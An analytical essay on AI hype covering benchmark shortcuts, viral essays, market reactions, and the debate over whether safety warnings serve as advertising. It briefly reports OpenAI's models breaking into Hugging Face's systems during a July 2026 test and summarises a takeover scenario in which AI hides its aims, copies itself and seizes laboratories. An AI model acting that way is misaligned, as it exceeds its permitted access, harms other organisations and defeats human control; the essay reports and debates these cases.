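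Describing machine behaviour in human terms is one source of AI hype. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, call this practice "glosslighting". A speaker uses a familiar word that also has a narrow technical meaning, and the audience assumes the familiar meaning. If anyone objects, the speaker can claim to have meant the technical one.

One of their examples is *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a well-known paper by Wei and colleagues, who found that a language model did better on problems when it wrote out intermediate steps before its answer. The researchers left open whether the model was actually "reasoning", but many more people will have read the title than that caveat. Another example is "agent", which to an engineer can mean a program that takes in information and selects actions. Google, however, has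 described its AI agents as showing "reasoning, planning, and memory", and journalists have gone on to ask who is to blame when agents make mistakes.

LaCroix and colleagues say that people can glosslight without intending to, because funders, journals and reporters reward exciting terms. This is plausible, but it makes the charge hard to test. Every science borrows ordinary words, and they accept that "agent" has a long and legitimate technical history. They argue from examples and didn't ask readers what they took the words to mean. They criticise "hallucination" for implying that a model has experiences, but users can at least learn from that one word that chatbots make things up.

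The press was spreading high expectations of computers long before chatbots. LaCroix and colleagues quote a 1950s New York Times report that the American navy expected its new computer to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence.

Benchmark scores can also mislead. A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare systems, but people often read a score on one as a measure of general ability. Suppose a test asks a model to choose the better of two arguments, and the correct ones happen to contain the word "not" more often. A model that looks for "not" will score well without following the arguments. Thais cites a real case of this kind, in which researchers traced the performance of BERT, a Google language model, on a test of argument comprehension to accidental statistical cues in the data.

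Even a sound test can be a poor guide to how a system will perform elsewhere. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Despite the company's claims about its performance, an outside audit found that the tool missed most cases and raised many false alarms. The hospitals' patients and records differed from those the developers had used. Such differences are a common cause of these failures, though Thais does not say whether they caused this one.

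Her examples of what language models could not do come from 2023 or earlier and are no guide to current systems. The warning about inferring general ability from a high score has held up better. A model may well have that ability, but researchers need to test it on new and different tasks before they can say so.

Publishing before review adds to these problems. AI researchers commonly post their work online as a preprint, before other specialists have checked it, and may announce it on social media the same day. In March 2023, for instance, researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, posted *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which argued that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early, incomplete form of AGI. They had tested a version that the public could not use, so outsiders could not repeat the experiments exactly. The claim spread worldwide before any reviewer could ask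 for changes.

Researchers have a good reason to use preprints, because review is slow. Bareis, for example, submitted his paper on ChatGPT in September 2024, and it appeared in 2026. Preprints also let critics respond within days. But journalists who report a preprint on the day it appears rely on its authors' judgement of their own work, and a correction rarely gets as much attention as the announcement.

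### "Something Big Is Happening"

An essayist with a large enough audience can spread expectations about AI without a newspaper or a research paper. Around 10 February 2026, Matt Shumer, the co-founder and chief executive of OthersideAI, posted a long essay on X comparing the present to February 2020, just before Covid-19 changed everyone's lives. His company makes the AI writing assistant HyperWrite, and he also invests in AI.

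In *Something big is happening in AI*, abridged for the business magazine Fortune, Shumer (2026) says he is no longer needed for the technical work of his job. He writes that he describes an app in plain English, leaves the computer for four hours and returns to a finished product that is "usually perfect". He expects the same to happen in law, finance, medicine and other professions, and reports that the people building the systems expect this within one to five years. He concludes that no work done on a computer is safe in the medium term.

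*"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*, a critical response written two days later, puts the post at over 20 million views within 24 hours. By Thursday morning X's counter showed 73 million, according to QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn’t Trying to Scare You* (2026), a copy of a New York magazine column. The column warns that the counter is not always reliable. A view may mean only that the post appeared on someone's screen. Shumer encouraged the essay's spread by asking readers to share it with people who, he wrote, would otherwise hear the news too late.

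His warning is also a sales pitch for AI. He advises readers to pay $20 a month for Claude or ChatGPT, spend an hour a day experimenting, and follow him on X to learn which model is best. Wikipedia's *Something Big Is Happening* reports that he told CNBC his "core message" was that workers should start using AI, and Brown, in *AI Industry's Big Flaw*, describes the essay as a call for faster adoption. He may believe what he wrote, but he also sells an AI product and gains from a larger following.

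Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, agreed with Matt Shumer's essay that AI could do complex, time-consuming tasks at record speed, but called its tone and its other conclusions irresponsible. Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, objected that Shumer's evidence was "almost entirely personal". He added that AI, unlike Covid-19, has to get through purchasing departments, regulations and liability rules before it can spread.

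The complaint about personal evidence is mostly fair. The longer version cites METR's chart of the length of task that AI can complete, but the claims about other professions rest largely on Shumer's own work and on conversations with a few lawyers. Generalising from building apps favours his argument, because a developer can quickly find out whether an app runs, while a bad clause in a contract may go unnoticed for years. Shumer also declares that the debate about whether AI is really improving is over. He writes that anyone who still doubts the improvement has not used current models, has an incentive to play them down or is relying on outdated experience. He doesn't allow for a critic who has used the latest models and has evidence against him.

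The essay did not start that month's fall in software shares. Shumer cites the fall as evidence for his argument, noting that software companies had already lost $1 trillion in market value in a single week.

### "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis"

On Sunday 22 February Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published a memo on the newsletter site Substack, written as if in June 2028. James van Geelen, who runs the firm, wrote it with Alap Shah, an AI entrepreneur and investor, according to eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI*. Like the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, it tells an imagined future as a story. In the memo, AI replaces so many office workers that consumer spending collapses. Unemployment reaches 10.2 per cent and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen by 38 per cent, according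 to Lichtenberg (2026).

The preface reproduced in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* calls the text "a scenario, not a prediction". The premise is that the authors' optimism about AI keeps proving right and that this turns out to be bad for the economy. The disaster therefore depends on AI doing everything its promoters hope. A careful reader would take the scenario as a conditional claim, with no estimate of how likely the condition is.

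American shares fell on Monday 23 February. In the financial newsletter *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, Linas reports that the Dow Jones lost 821 points, while IBM fell nearly 13 per cent, the investment firm KKR 9 per cent and the delivery company DoorDash 6.6 per cent. He also says that 16 million people read the viral AI report on X and that it "moved" the Dow. The Independent's *Doomsday AI report goes viral* (2026) states that it "caused stock prices to tumble". Fortune (2026) was more cautious, writing that the report had "seemingly sparked" the volatility, as was Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026), which said it might have "partly caused" the dip.

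The cautious wording fits the evidence better. Citrini published on a Sunday, when the exchanges were closed, so nobody can compare prices a few minutes before and after. Kelvin Learns Investing (2026), in *This Citrini Research Article Is Driving the Market Sell Off*, says many people blamed new tariff threats for Monday's fall, but prefers the Citrini explanation. Tariffs are taxes on imported goods, so they would be an odd reason to sell software and payment companies in particular. Worry about AI better explains those falls, but investors had been worrying for weeks. The fund manager Marcellus describes shares in several industries as already "hammered". DePorre (2026), in *'Global Intelligence Crisis' Takes the Market Down*, calls Citrini's text the main reason for the selling but also describes "an already nervous market".

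A better test would compare the companies the memo named with similar companies it left out. If shares in the named companies fell much further, and no other news explained the difference, the memo probably contributed to the fall. Without such a comparison, the most reasonable conclusion is that the memo gave nervous investors a vivid reason to sell, but that how much of the fall it caused is unknown.

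Lichtenberg reports that the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal on macroeconomic grounds. Greenberg, who writes about market risks, saw the fall as a sign of how fragile share prices were. Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compared the reaction to the one that followed Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion. He says the play panicked thousands of Americans, although the broadcast occasionally reminded them that it was fiction. Historians including Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow have argued that newspapers greatly exaggerated that panic, and the essay's effect on the market may have been exaggerated too.

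### Claims that AI is failing

Doubts about AI can spread on thin evidence too. In June 2022, according to an article that Vicsek and colleagues quote, the Wall Street Journal reported that researchers thought it was time to "reset expectations". ChatGPT came out five months later. It didn't prove those researchers wrong, because they were criticising what companies said about existing systems. But a reader who expected a quiet few years for AI would have been badly surprised.

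The best-known example is the claim that 95 per cent of companies' AI pilots fail. It comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 business leaders and reviewed about 300 publicly announced AI projects. They concluded that 95 per cent of organisations were getting no return from generative AI, and many news reports presented this as the failure rate for pilots.

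The report's figures on AI tools for specific business tasks tell a different story. Of the organisations studied, 60 per cent had evaluated such tools, 20 per cent had reached the pilot stage and 5 per cent had put one into production. The other 95 per cent therefore includes the 80 per cent that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, the share reaching production was:

5 ÷ 20 = 25 per cent

On these figures, three in four pilots stalled, which is still a poor result for companies that had promised a revolution. General-purpose chatbots did better, and nearly 40 per cent of organisations reported deploying one.

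The claim about returns is also weaker than it sounds. A company that has not measured its savings has no measurable return, but it may still have saved money. The sample was small and not random. NANDA had a stake in the subject because it develops technology for networks of AI agents, and the report recommended systems that can remember and learn over the static tools it criticised. Sceptics repeated the 95 per cent figure as proof that AI didn't work, although it came from people who were promoting a newer kind of AI.

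## The view that warnings of catastrophe work as advertising

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, and accused it and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". He wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, agreed and put the risk of extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public. Several critics replied that the posts were marketing.

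### The argument in steps

Few of these critics set out their whole argument, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Anyone who warns that AI could cause human extinction implies that AI is, or soon will be, extraordinarily capable.
2. Investors and customers pay for capability.
3. The people giving the warning sell AI or work for companies that do.
4. So the warning promotes their product.

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con* (2025), defend the first premise. In an interview for KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender says that "doomerism is another kind of AI hype", because telling people that a system will kill them all also tells them that it is very powerful. She says enthusiasts and doomers agree that AI is real, imminent and unstoppable, and disagree only about whether it will solve our problems or kill us.

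Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, argues for the second premise in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He reasons that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technologies in history, and that nothing could be more powerful than a technology able to end the human species. He adds that the sales pitch has become more frenzied as the companies have run through their cash.

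The third premise adds less to the argument than it seems to. Geoffrey Hinton has warned of extinction since leaving Google, and his warning implies just as much AI capability as a chief executive's. An insider may be more believable because she has seen unreleased models, but listeners also have more reason to discount what she says. Hanna supports this premise by saying that Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, works at OpenAI, but he had left the company about a year before he published it.

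### Planned or not

One version of the charge is that executives know fear sells and use it deliberately. Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, takes this view in *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* (The Straits Times, April 2026), writing that "Fear, it turns out, is the ultimate sales pitch." In 2019 OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 as too dangerous, then released it anyway, and Olson says the only result was more curiosity about the company. In 2026 Anthropic said that its Mythos model, which had found unknown security flaws in several operating systems, was too dangerous for general release, and publicised this with what Olson calls a slick video. She admits that without access to the model she can't tell how far Anthropic exaggerated.

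Marx (2026) makes the same accusation in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, whose full title gives profit as the motive. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the British campaign Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) calls the predictions "self-promotion masquerading as self-criticism". But Jones also thinks that AI systems might build bioweapons or attack critical infrastructure, and he calls those risks serious. So he objects to people like Coxon offering round numbers without evidence, rather than to frightening warnings as such.

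In the functional version of this view, a warning helps sell AI whatever the speaker intends. Serazio says that the hand-wringing in Silicon Valley is part of the sale, "intentional or not", and that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made the same point in Undark in 2023 about the extinction statement. He wrote that "Doomsaying is great marketing", although he knew many of the signatories and thought most of them were genuinely concerned.

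Despite the title of his Jacobin essay, *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. In his account, their fear also gives them a reason to keep building, because they think worse people will make the technology if conscientious people don't.

A company could benefit from sincere fears without anyone planning it. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* grants that there are plenty of true believers, but says their vision became the industry standard at least partly because it was convenient. If so, companies don't have to invent warnings, because they can hire, fund and repeat people whose honest fears happen to suit them. This seems to me the most plausible of the critics' accounts, but it would be stronger with evidence of which researchers the companies promoted and which they ignored.

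Other critics allow that the people giving the warnings may believe them. The New Republic's *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?* claims that the industry keeps repeating the warning because "it excites investors", yet gives Coxon the benefit of the doubt. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* suggests that technology companies promoted the myth of their own genius so well that they came to believe it. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* lists cynical marketing, the pleasure of thinking that one's work decides the fate of humanity, and sincere belief as possible explanations. All three could be true of the same engineer, since people often believe things that flatter them.

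The claim that executives deliberately use warnings as advertising needs evidence of what they planned, such as a memo or a record of testing frightening messages on investors. Olson infers the plan from public behaviour. She notes, for example, that Sam Altman told a reporter about the privacy risks of his first start-up's main product, and years later told the Senate that AI could "go quite wrong". But this candour would look the same to an outsider whether or not it was calculated.

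Serazio's own research fits poorly with the view that companies deliberately use warnings of catastrophe as advertising. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency. In the ones he describes, AI organises a book club, writes a child's fan letter and handles a eulogy. If a company thought fear was its best sales pitch, it might be expected to use fear in its commercials too. Olson could reply that companies aim the warnings at investors rather than at the households that commercials are made for.

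### Accidents as publicity

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test. According to Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), Seymour argues that OpenAI had connected the models to tools and loosened their restrictions, so they did what it had set them up to do. On this reading, the story of an escape made the models look more autonomous and powerful than they were.

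He bases this on the view that a language model has goals only in the sense that a thermostat does. He argues that people who predict extinction mistake a pattern in its behaviour for an inner drive. He may be right about inner drives, but the danger doesn't depend on them, just as a chess program can take your queen without wanting to win.

TechCrunch's editors discussed the same incident in a conversation reported by the Chinese site 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026). Kirsten Korosec thought that companies might be showing off without meaning to, because nobody worries about losing control of a weak model. Sean O'Kane replied that the recent incidents looked to him like the work of companies that had not fully mastered their models, not like polished publicity. His objection weakens the claim that companies advertise this way on purpose, but it doesn't refute Korosec, since an embarrassing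 accident can still advertise a model's strength.

Seymour's other example is OpenAI's claim to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. He objects that the company built on the work of two mathematicians, that nobody had reviewed the result and that the Clay Mathematics Institute still counted the problem as unsolved. Even if he is right, OpenAI's claim would be an ordinary boast, which has no bearing on whether warnings of catastrophe work as advertising.

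### Experiments on admitting weaknesses

Olson supports her argument with psychology studies dating back to the 1940s. She writes that they show people can argue more persuasively by acknowledging the weaknesses of their case, especially to educated or sceptical audiences.

In the classic experiment, from 1945, Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield played American soldiers recorded talks arguing that the war against Japan would last at least two years after Germany's defeat. One version gave only the reasons for expecting a long war, while the other also mentioned reasons for expecting a short one. On average, both changed the soldiers' estimates by about the same amount. The two-sided talk worked better on men who had finished high school and on those who had expected a short war, and the one-sided talk worked better on the rest.

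Reviews of later experiments found that, outside advertising, a message that raises an objection and answers it is more persuasive than a one-sided message, but one that leaves the objection unanswered is less persuasive. The few studies of advertisements that answered an objection found no significant gain in credibility or persuasion.

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos resembles a message in which the speaker raises an objection and answers it. The company presented the danger together with Project Glasswing, in which it works with technology firms to protect their software before the model's release. Hubinger's post is more like a message that leaves the objection unanswered, because he said that Anthropic was trying to prevent a catastrophe but had not yet solved the problem. If the experiments applied to him, his post would have weakened his employer's case. But speakers in these studies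 concede a weakness to win agreement on something else, whereas the danger was Coxon and Hubinger's main point.

The effects are small in any case. O’Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don’t Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that persuaders face, including whether to use a one-sided or a two-sided message. The typical average effect was a correlation of about 0.10, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in persuasion that the choice accounts for:

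0.10² = 0.01, or 1 per cent

The results also varied so much that the option that usually did better could easily do worse in the next study. These figures make it hard to believe that executives have found a dependable technique. But they compare one form of message with another, so they don't show that warnings fail to persuade anyone.

### Experiments on warning labels

Research on violent television offers another possible explanation. Psychologists call it the "forbidden fruit" effect when a warning makes people want a programme more, and the "tainted fruit" effect when it puts them off. Wren's *Forbidden Fruit vs. Tainted Fruit* summarises three experiments that Brad Bushman and Angela Stack published in 1996.

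In the first, warning labels increased people's interest in violent programmes, especially when the warning came from an authority such as the US Surgeon General, the government's leading spokesman on public health. In the second, labelled programmes particularly interested people who tend to resist being told what to do, a trait called reactance. In the third, Bushman and Stack found that people were more interested when a label added "viewer discretion is advised" to the description "this film contains some violence" than when it gave the description alone.

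The effect may depend on age. Gosselt et al. (2012) cite an earlier overview in which high age ratings and content warnings attracted children and adolescents aged 8 to 17 but might put off younger children.

Much of this may not apply to AI. Violence is part of what draws people to a violent film, but few companies buy software because it seems dangerous. The film warning came from the Surgeon General, who does not sell films, whereas Hubinger works for the company that sells Claude. His post also did not tell anyone to avoid Claude, so it was closer to the plain description, which attracted people less.

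Withholding a model is a better parallel. Anthropic let only a few vetted companies use Mythos, and the firms it turned away may well have wanted the model more as a result. But the people in the experiments were choosing entertainment, not spending an employer's money on a system they would have to justify to its directors.

### From "dangerous" to "useful for my firm"

The numbered argument is weakest between its first two premises, where "capability" changes meaning. A warning of extinction implies that AI could do enormous harm, but customers pay for AI that does what they want.

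In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport imagines Ford warning in a glossy report that its F-150 pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and adding that it can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist. He wants to show how absurdly AI companies communicate. His example also counts against the advertising theory, because nobody would conclude from that report that the F-150 is an impressive truck.

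Defenders of the theory can answer that a truck catches fire because something in it has failed, while the AI in an extinction scenario succeeds at very difficult tasks. In the scenario that Seymour describes and rejects, the AI hides its aims, copies itself to other computers, takes over laboratories and hires people to help. An AI that could do all this could presumably also run a warehouse. Serazio makes the same leap when he jokes that an AI able to end civilisation can surely answer a few of your work emails. The Contrarian compares AI companies to weapons manufacturers, which have also profited from predictions of apocalypse. The comparison works if the customer is an army, which wants destructive power, but less well if the customer is an insurance office.

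They could add that a burning truck hurts its owner, while extinction would kill customers and non-customers alike, and one firm's subscription hardly changes the odds of it. A purely selfish buyer can therefore ignore the risk of extinction and be impressed by the capability.

Smaller accidents are harder to ignore. Suppose that a firm expects an AI agent to save it $1 million a year, with a 0.1 per cent chance of an accident costing $200 million. The expected loss is $200,000, so the agent is worth $800,000 a year. Then a warning persuades the directors that the agent is both more capable and harder to control. They now expect it to save $1.5 million, but put the chance of an accident at 0.5 per cent:

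$1.5 million − ($200 million × 0.005) = $0.5 million

The directors are more impressed than before but would pay less. With other invented figures they would pay more, so the argument alone can't show whether impressing them raises what they would pay.

Shareholders share in the gains if the technology succeeds, and they can lose only what they invested, however much damage the company does. A warning that makes both huge success and disaster seem more likely could therefore attract investors while repelling cautious customers. This would fit Korosec's suggestion that the market might value a company more highly because its models seem dangerous.

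The gap also depends on the kind of danger. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. That warning nearly describes the product's purpose, because the employer saves the salary the worker loses. Willison (2025) quotes the writer Cory Doctorow, who says AI companies promise investors that AI will do your job and your boss will split your salary with the AI company. Mythos is an intermediate case, since an ability to find security flaws helps the software's owner as well as thieves. Loss of control means that the machine won't do what its owner wants, which is a strange thing to advertise. Olson groups all three kinds of warning together, but the advertising theory is much more convincing for warnings about jobs than for warnings about extinction.

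Calo and Hanna have an answer to the problem. Calo argues that once people believe AI is powerful, their immediate fear is that they will be left behind if they don't adopt it. Hanna likewise says that AI hype depends on the fear of missing out. This fear, which also pushes technology companies to build data centres, could lead their customers to buy AI without knowing what it is good for. But an impressive demonstration would create the same fear without suggesting that the product could kill the people who buy it.

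### What would count against the functional version

The functional version is easy to protect from evidence because it can be made to fit opposite outcomes, so it doesn't explain either one. A critic can say that a warning worked if investors buy after it, and that the company might have done even worse without it if they don't. A critic can also say that a company that warns is advertising its power and that one that stays silent is hiding its risks.

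A caption in Seymour's essay says the extinction talk "hasn't hurt business". This claim is weaker than the title's, since many things that don't hurt business aren't advertisements. The New Republic observes that AI leaders often raise enormous sums after giving ominous warnings. But they do both so often that fundraising would regularly follow a warning by chance.

To test the theory properly, its defenders would have to say in advance whom the warnings are supposed to persuade and how they would measure the effect. They might predict that companies that warn of extinction attract more investment than equally capable companies that don't. It would count against the theory if both groups attracted the same investment, or if customers delayed contracts and investors demanded a lower price after a warning.

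Researchers would also have to separate the warning's effect from that of any news released with it. Anthropic warned about Mythos while presenting evidence of the flaws the model had found, so an interested buyer may have been responding to that evidence. Researchers could show two groups of purchasing managers the same test results, give only one group the developer's warning that later versions could kill everyone, and ask both how much they would pay for the model. If the warned group offered the same price or less, the result would count against the functional version, at least for customers. The researchers could then repeat the experiment with fund managers.

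The view fits the general public poorly. Serazio himself calls AI "deeply unpopular", after more than three years of prominent warnings. This is not decisive, because people buy things they dislike and investors matter more to these companies than popularity does. Jones thinks the constant predictions have made the public more suspicious of the companies' claims. If so, the warnings are losing their value as advertising, because a warning makes a product look powerful only to people who believe it.

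## The view that safety advocates feed hype without intending to

The advertising theory is mainly about people who sell AI. A related criticism also covers people who don't, such as independent scientists, campaigners and charity-funded researchers. According to this view, even if all their warnings are honest, they unintentionally raise expectations of AI by adopting the industry's picture of the future, lending it the authority of people with nothing to sell, and producing charts and stories that investors can use.

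### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, published the best-known version of this view in his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*. Belshaw reprints its main passages in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*. Vinsel complains about critics who accept a promoter's picture of extraordinary change but replace the benefits with dangers, "as if they take press releases from startups and cover them with hellscapes". He defines criti-hype as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". He blames academics as well as journalists. He says that since at least the 1990s, university researchers have won grants to study the social and moral side of emerging technologies, and many of them have repeated or exaggerated the promoters' most dramatic claims.

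Vinsel's standard example is social media. In Horning's account of it in *The postman always rings twice*, critics who warned that targeted advertisements control people's minds were repeating the industry's own doubtful claims about how well its advertising worked. Vinsel made a similar complaint about Tristan Harris, a campaigner who appeared in the documentary *The Social Dilemma*. According to *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt's 2023 Techdirt polemic, he said Harris had no evidence that designers could give people thoughts they didn't intend to have. Vinsel wants critics to check whether a technology works as advertised before they worry about what it will do.

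Other writers soon applied the word to AI. *Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype* uses it for the press coverage of an open letter on AI's dangers, arguing that newspapers repeated the letter's dramatic claims uncritically and sensationalized them further. Vice interviewed Vinsel in June 2023 for a podcast about predictions of AI doom.

Vinsel's term fits some of these warnings better than others. It fits a columnist who fed on hype in 2023 by recasting OpenAI's forecasts as predictions of disaster. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, was warning about superhuman machines in the 2000s, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. OpenAI did not exist yet, so neither could have borrowed from its press releases. If anything, the founders of AI companies borrowed from Yudkowsky and Bostrom, whose work they had read.

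Vinsel returned to the subject in 2024. The National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises his complaint that academics who publicly denounce the harms of technology often choose to study the latest hyped invention, which few people use yet and which has harmed almost nobody. That is a fair criticism of someone who studied the ethics of brain implants instead of payday-loan software, but it applies less well to research on chatbots, which many millions of people were already using by then.

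### How an "if" becomes a "then"

In *If and Then*, the philosopher Nordmann (2007) made much the same argument about nanotechnology, which is engineering on the scale of molecules. Ethicists were then debating immortality and mind-reading machines. He noticed that their sentences tended to begin with a possibility and end with a demand. For example, if factories could build things molecule by molecule within 20 to 50 years, then people should prepare for global abundance and a new kind of economy. By the end of the sentence, the writer no longer treats the possibility as doubtful. Nordmann calls this "foreshortening the conditional".

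His clearest example is about ageing. If doctors could ever stop people ageing, society would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. Some campaigners dropped the "if" and claimed that anyone who questions the research now is complicit in murder, however unlikely it is to succeed.

Nordmann also describes ethical concern as a scarce resource, so concern about incredible futures takes attention away from technologies already in development. Debate about a possible future can be treated as evidence that it is plausible. He quotes a Guardian article that described routine brain implants as "anything but" far-fetched. The article supported this by pointing out that scientists and others were arguing about the idea, and offered no assessment from cognitive scientists. *Against nanoethics*, a summary of his paper, makes the general point that early ethical concern lends credibility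 to futures whose likelihood nobody has rigorously tested.

*Talking existential risk into being* (Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen, 2024) quotes a similar example, a speech that Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, gave at the United Nations in September 2023. Dowden responded to people who thought warnings about superintelligent AI belonged in science fiction by reading out the 22-word extinction statement, which he called "expert consensus". The statement gives no date or probability, and many experts disagreed with it. Dowden also said that the starting gun had been fired in a global race, and his government's declared aim was to make Britain "a global AI superpower". Scientists had signed the statement to urge caution, but Dowden used it in a speech about competing.

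The rest of their paper is less convincing. They test what they call the existential threat argument, the claim that AGI is possible or even inevitable and could cause human extinction if nobody controls it. They judge it by a standard from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people trying to reach an understanding must say what is true, mean what they say and respect norms that others can accept as right. They conclude that the argument fails all three requirements.

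Westerstrand and colleagues dispute the truth of the warnings by relying on philosophers who deny that intelligence is a property of the brain's matter. They infer that the idea of building an intelligent machine is confused. Many philosophers reject this view, and even if it were correct, a program could still break into a hospital's computers without being intelligent in their sense. Westerstrand and colleagues also accept that AI would be an existential risk if people put it in charge of nuclear weapons. They question the speakers' sincerity using selected examples, and admit that some speakers probably believe what they say. They also object that the existential-risk argument presents AI development as unstoppable. This objection applies to Dowden, but hardly to the signatories of the March 2023 letter, who wanted to stop part of that development for six months.

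Nordmann explains in a footnote how a warning can avoid his criticism. He doesn't object to the claim that the Netherlands will be under water within a few decades if current warming trends continue, because it led people to ask whether the trends would continue and what could stop them. A warning about AI also avoids the criticism if its author examines the condition it depends on. An author can also remind readers of the condition by giving its probability. A family with a 1 per cent chance of a house fire buys insurance without believing that the house will burn down. But insurers can estimate that chance from records of past fires, and there are no such records for AGI.

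In reply to Nordmann and others, Michelfelder, in *Dirty hands, speculative minds, and smart machines*, asks whether speculation might have advantages for ethicists, looking mainly at computing. One of Nordmann's own examples supports her. In 2007 he listed as premature the worry that criminal law would have to change as machines became more autonomous. Who is responsible for a machine's acts became a practical question in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Molecular factories, by contrast, are still distant. The two sentences have the same form, so a reader can use the form to tell that a writer has skipped a step, but not to tell which possibility deserves attention.

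### The movement's part in founding AI companies

People who feared advanced AI also helped to start three of the companies that build it.

Yudkowsky co-founded a research institute in 2000 that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, which the investor Peter Thiel helped to fund. In 2010 Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who were starting DeepMind in London, used the conference to meet Thiel, and he became their first major investor. Cade Metz tells this story in *Genius Makers* (2021).

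Bostrom's *Superintelligence* influenced the founders of OpenAI. Musk recommended it on Twitter in August 2014. Altman's *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015) calls superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and recommends the book as the best thing he had seen on the subject. In a May 2015 email that became public when Musk sued OpenAI years later, Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. Fortune (2023) reports that the founders made OpenAI a non-profit in response to Google's $600 million purchase of DeepMind, because they feared that Google's lead would become a monopoly. Yudkowsky's conference had earlier helped DeepMind get started.

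Money from the movement followed in March 2017, when Open Philanthropy announced a grant to OpenAI of $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy wrote that it expected most of the benefit to come from the influence the partnership gave it over OpenAI, rather than from the money. It also disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, and was engaged to Amodei's sister. The grant was nearly a quarter of the roughly $130.5 million that OpenAI says its non-profit has received in total donations.

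Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Wilcox (2026), in a hostile column for Blaze Media, says that Jaan Tallinn led the company's first large funding round, worth $124 million, and that Sam Bankman-Fried led a much larger one in 2022. Anthropic's announcements confirm both. Tallinn co-founded Skype and the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud, was then the best-known donor in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with money and careers. Tallinn told the news site Semafor in 2023 that he thought his strategy of investing in AI companies to make them safer had failed.

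On 3 February 2023 Altman posted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Smoking Robot (2023) reproduces the post, in which Altman says that Yudkowsky interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind raise money when hardly anyone took the goal seriously, and was "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. Yudkowsky saw OpenAI's creation as a disaster, and later that month he said on a podcast that he had cried alone at night over it. *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) suggests that Altman may have been trolling him. Altman probably did mean to annoy him, and the comparison with "anyone else" is hard to take literally. But Altman was there when OpenAI began, and his own writing from 2015 supports his account of its origins.

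### What would have happened without them

Advanced AI would very probably have arrived without the safety movement. The modern boom in neural networks began at the University of Toronto in 2012, and Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017. Neither group depended on the movement. Google, Facebook and several Chinese companies had the money and good commercial reasons to continue.

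The movement more plausibly affected when the chatbot boom began. OpenAI bet on larger language models earlier and more heavily than its rivals, and Amodei, who was already worried about AI risk, led much of that work. Google had built a chatbot called LaMDA but kept it from the public until ChatGPT pressured it to compete. Without OpenAI, the boom might have begun a year or two later, though this is a guess.

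The early money probably mattered more than its size suggests. Open Philanthropy's $30 million was small compared with the $1 billion that Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, but Microsoft was investing in a laboratory that already had results. Few other investors would have backed DeepMind in 2010. By the time Amazon and Google put billions into Anthropic, it had a working model and could easily have found other investors.

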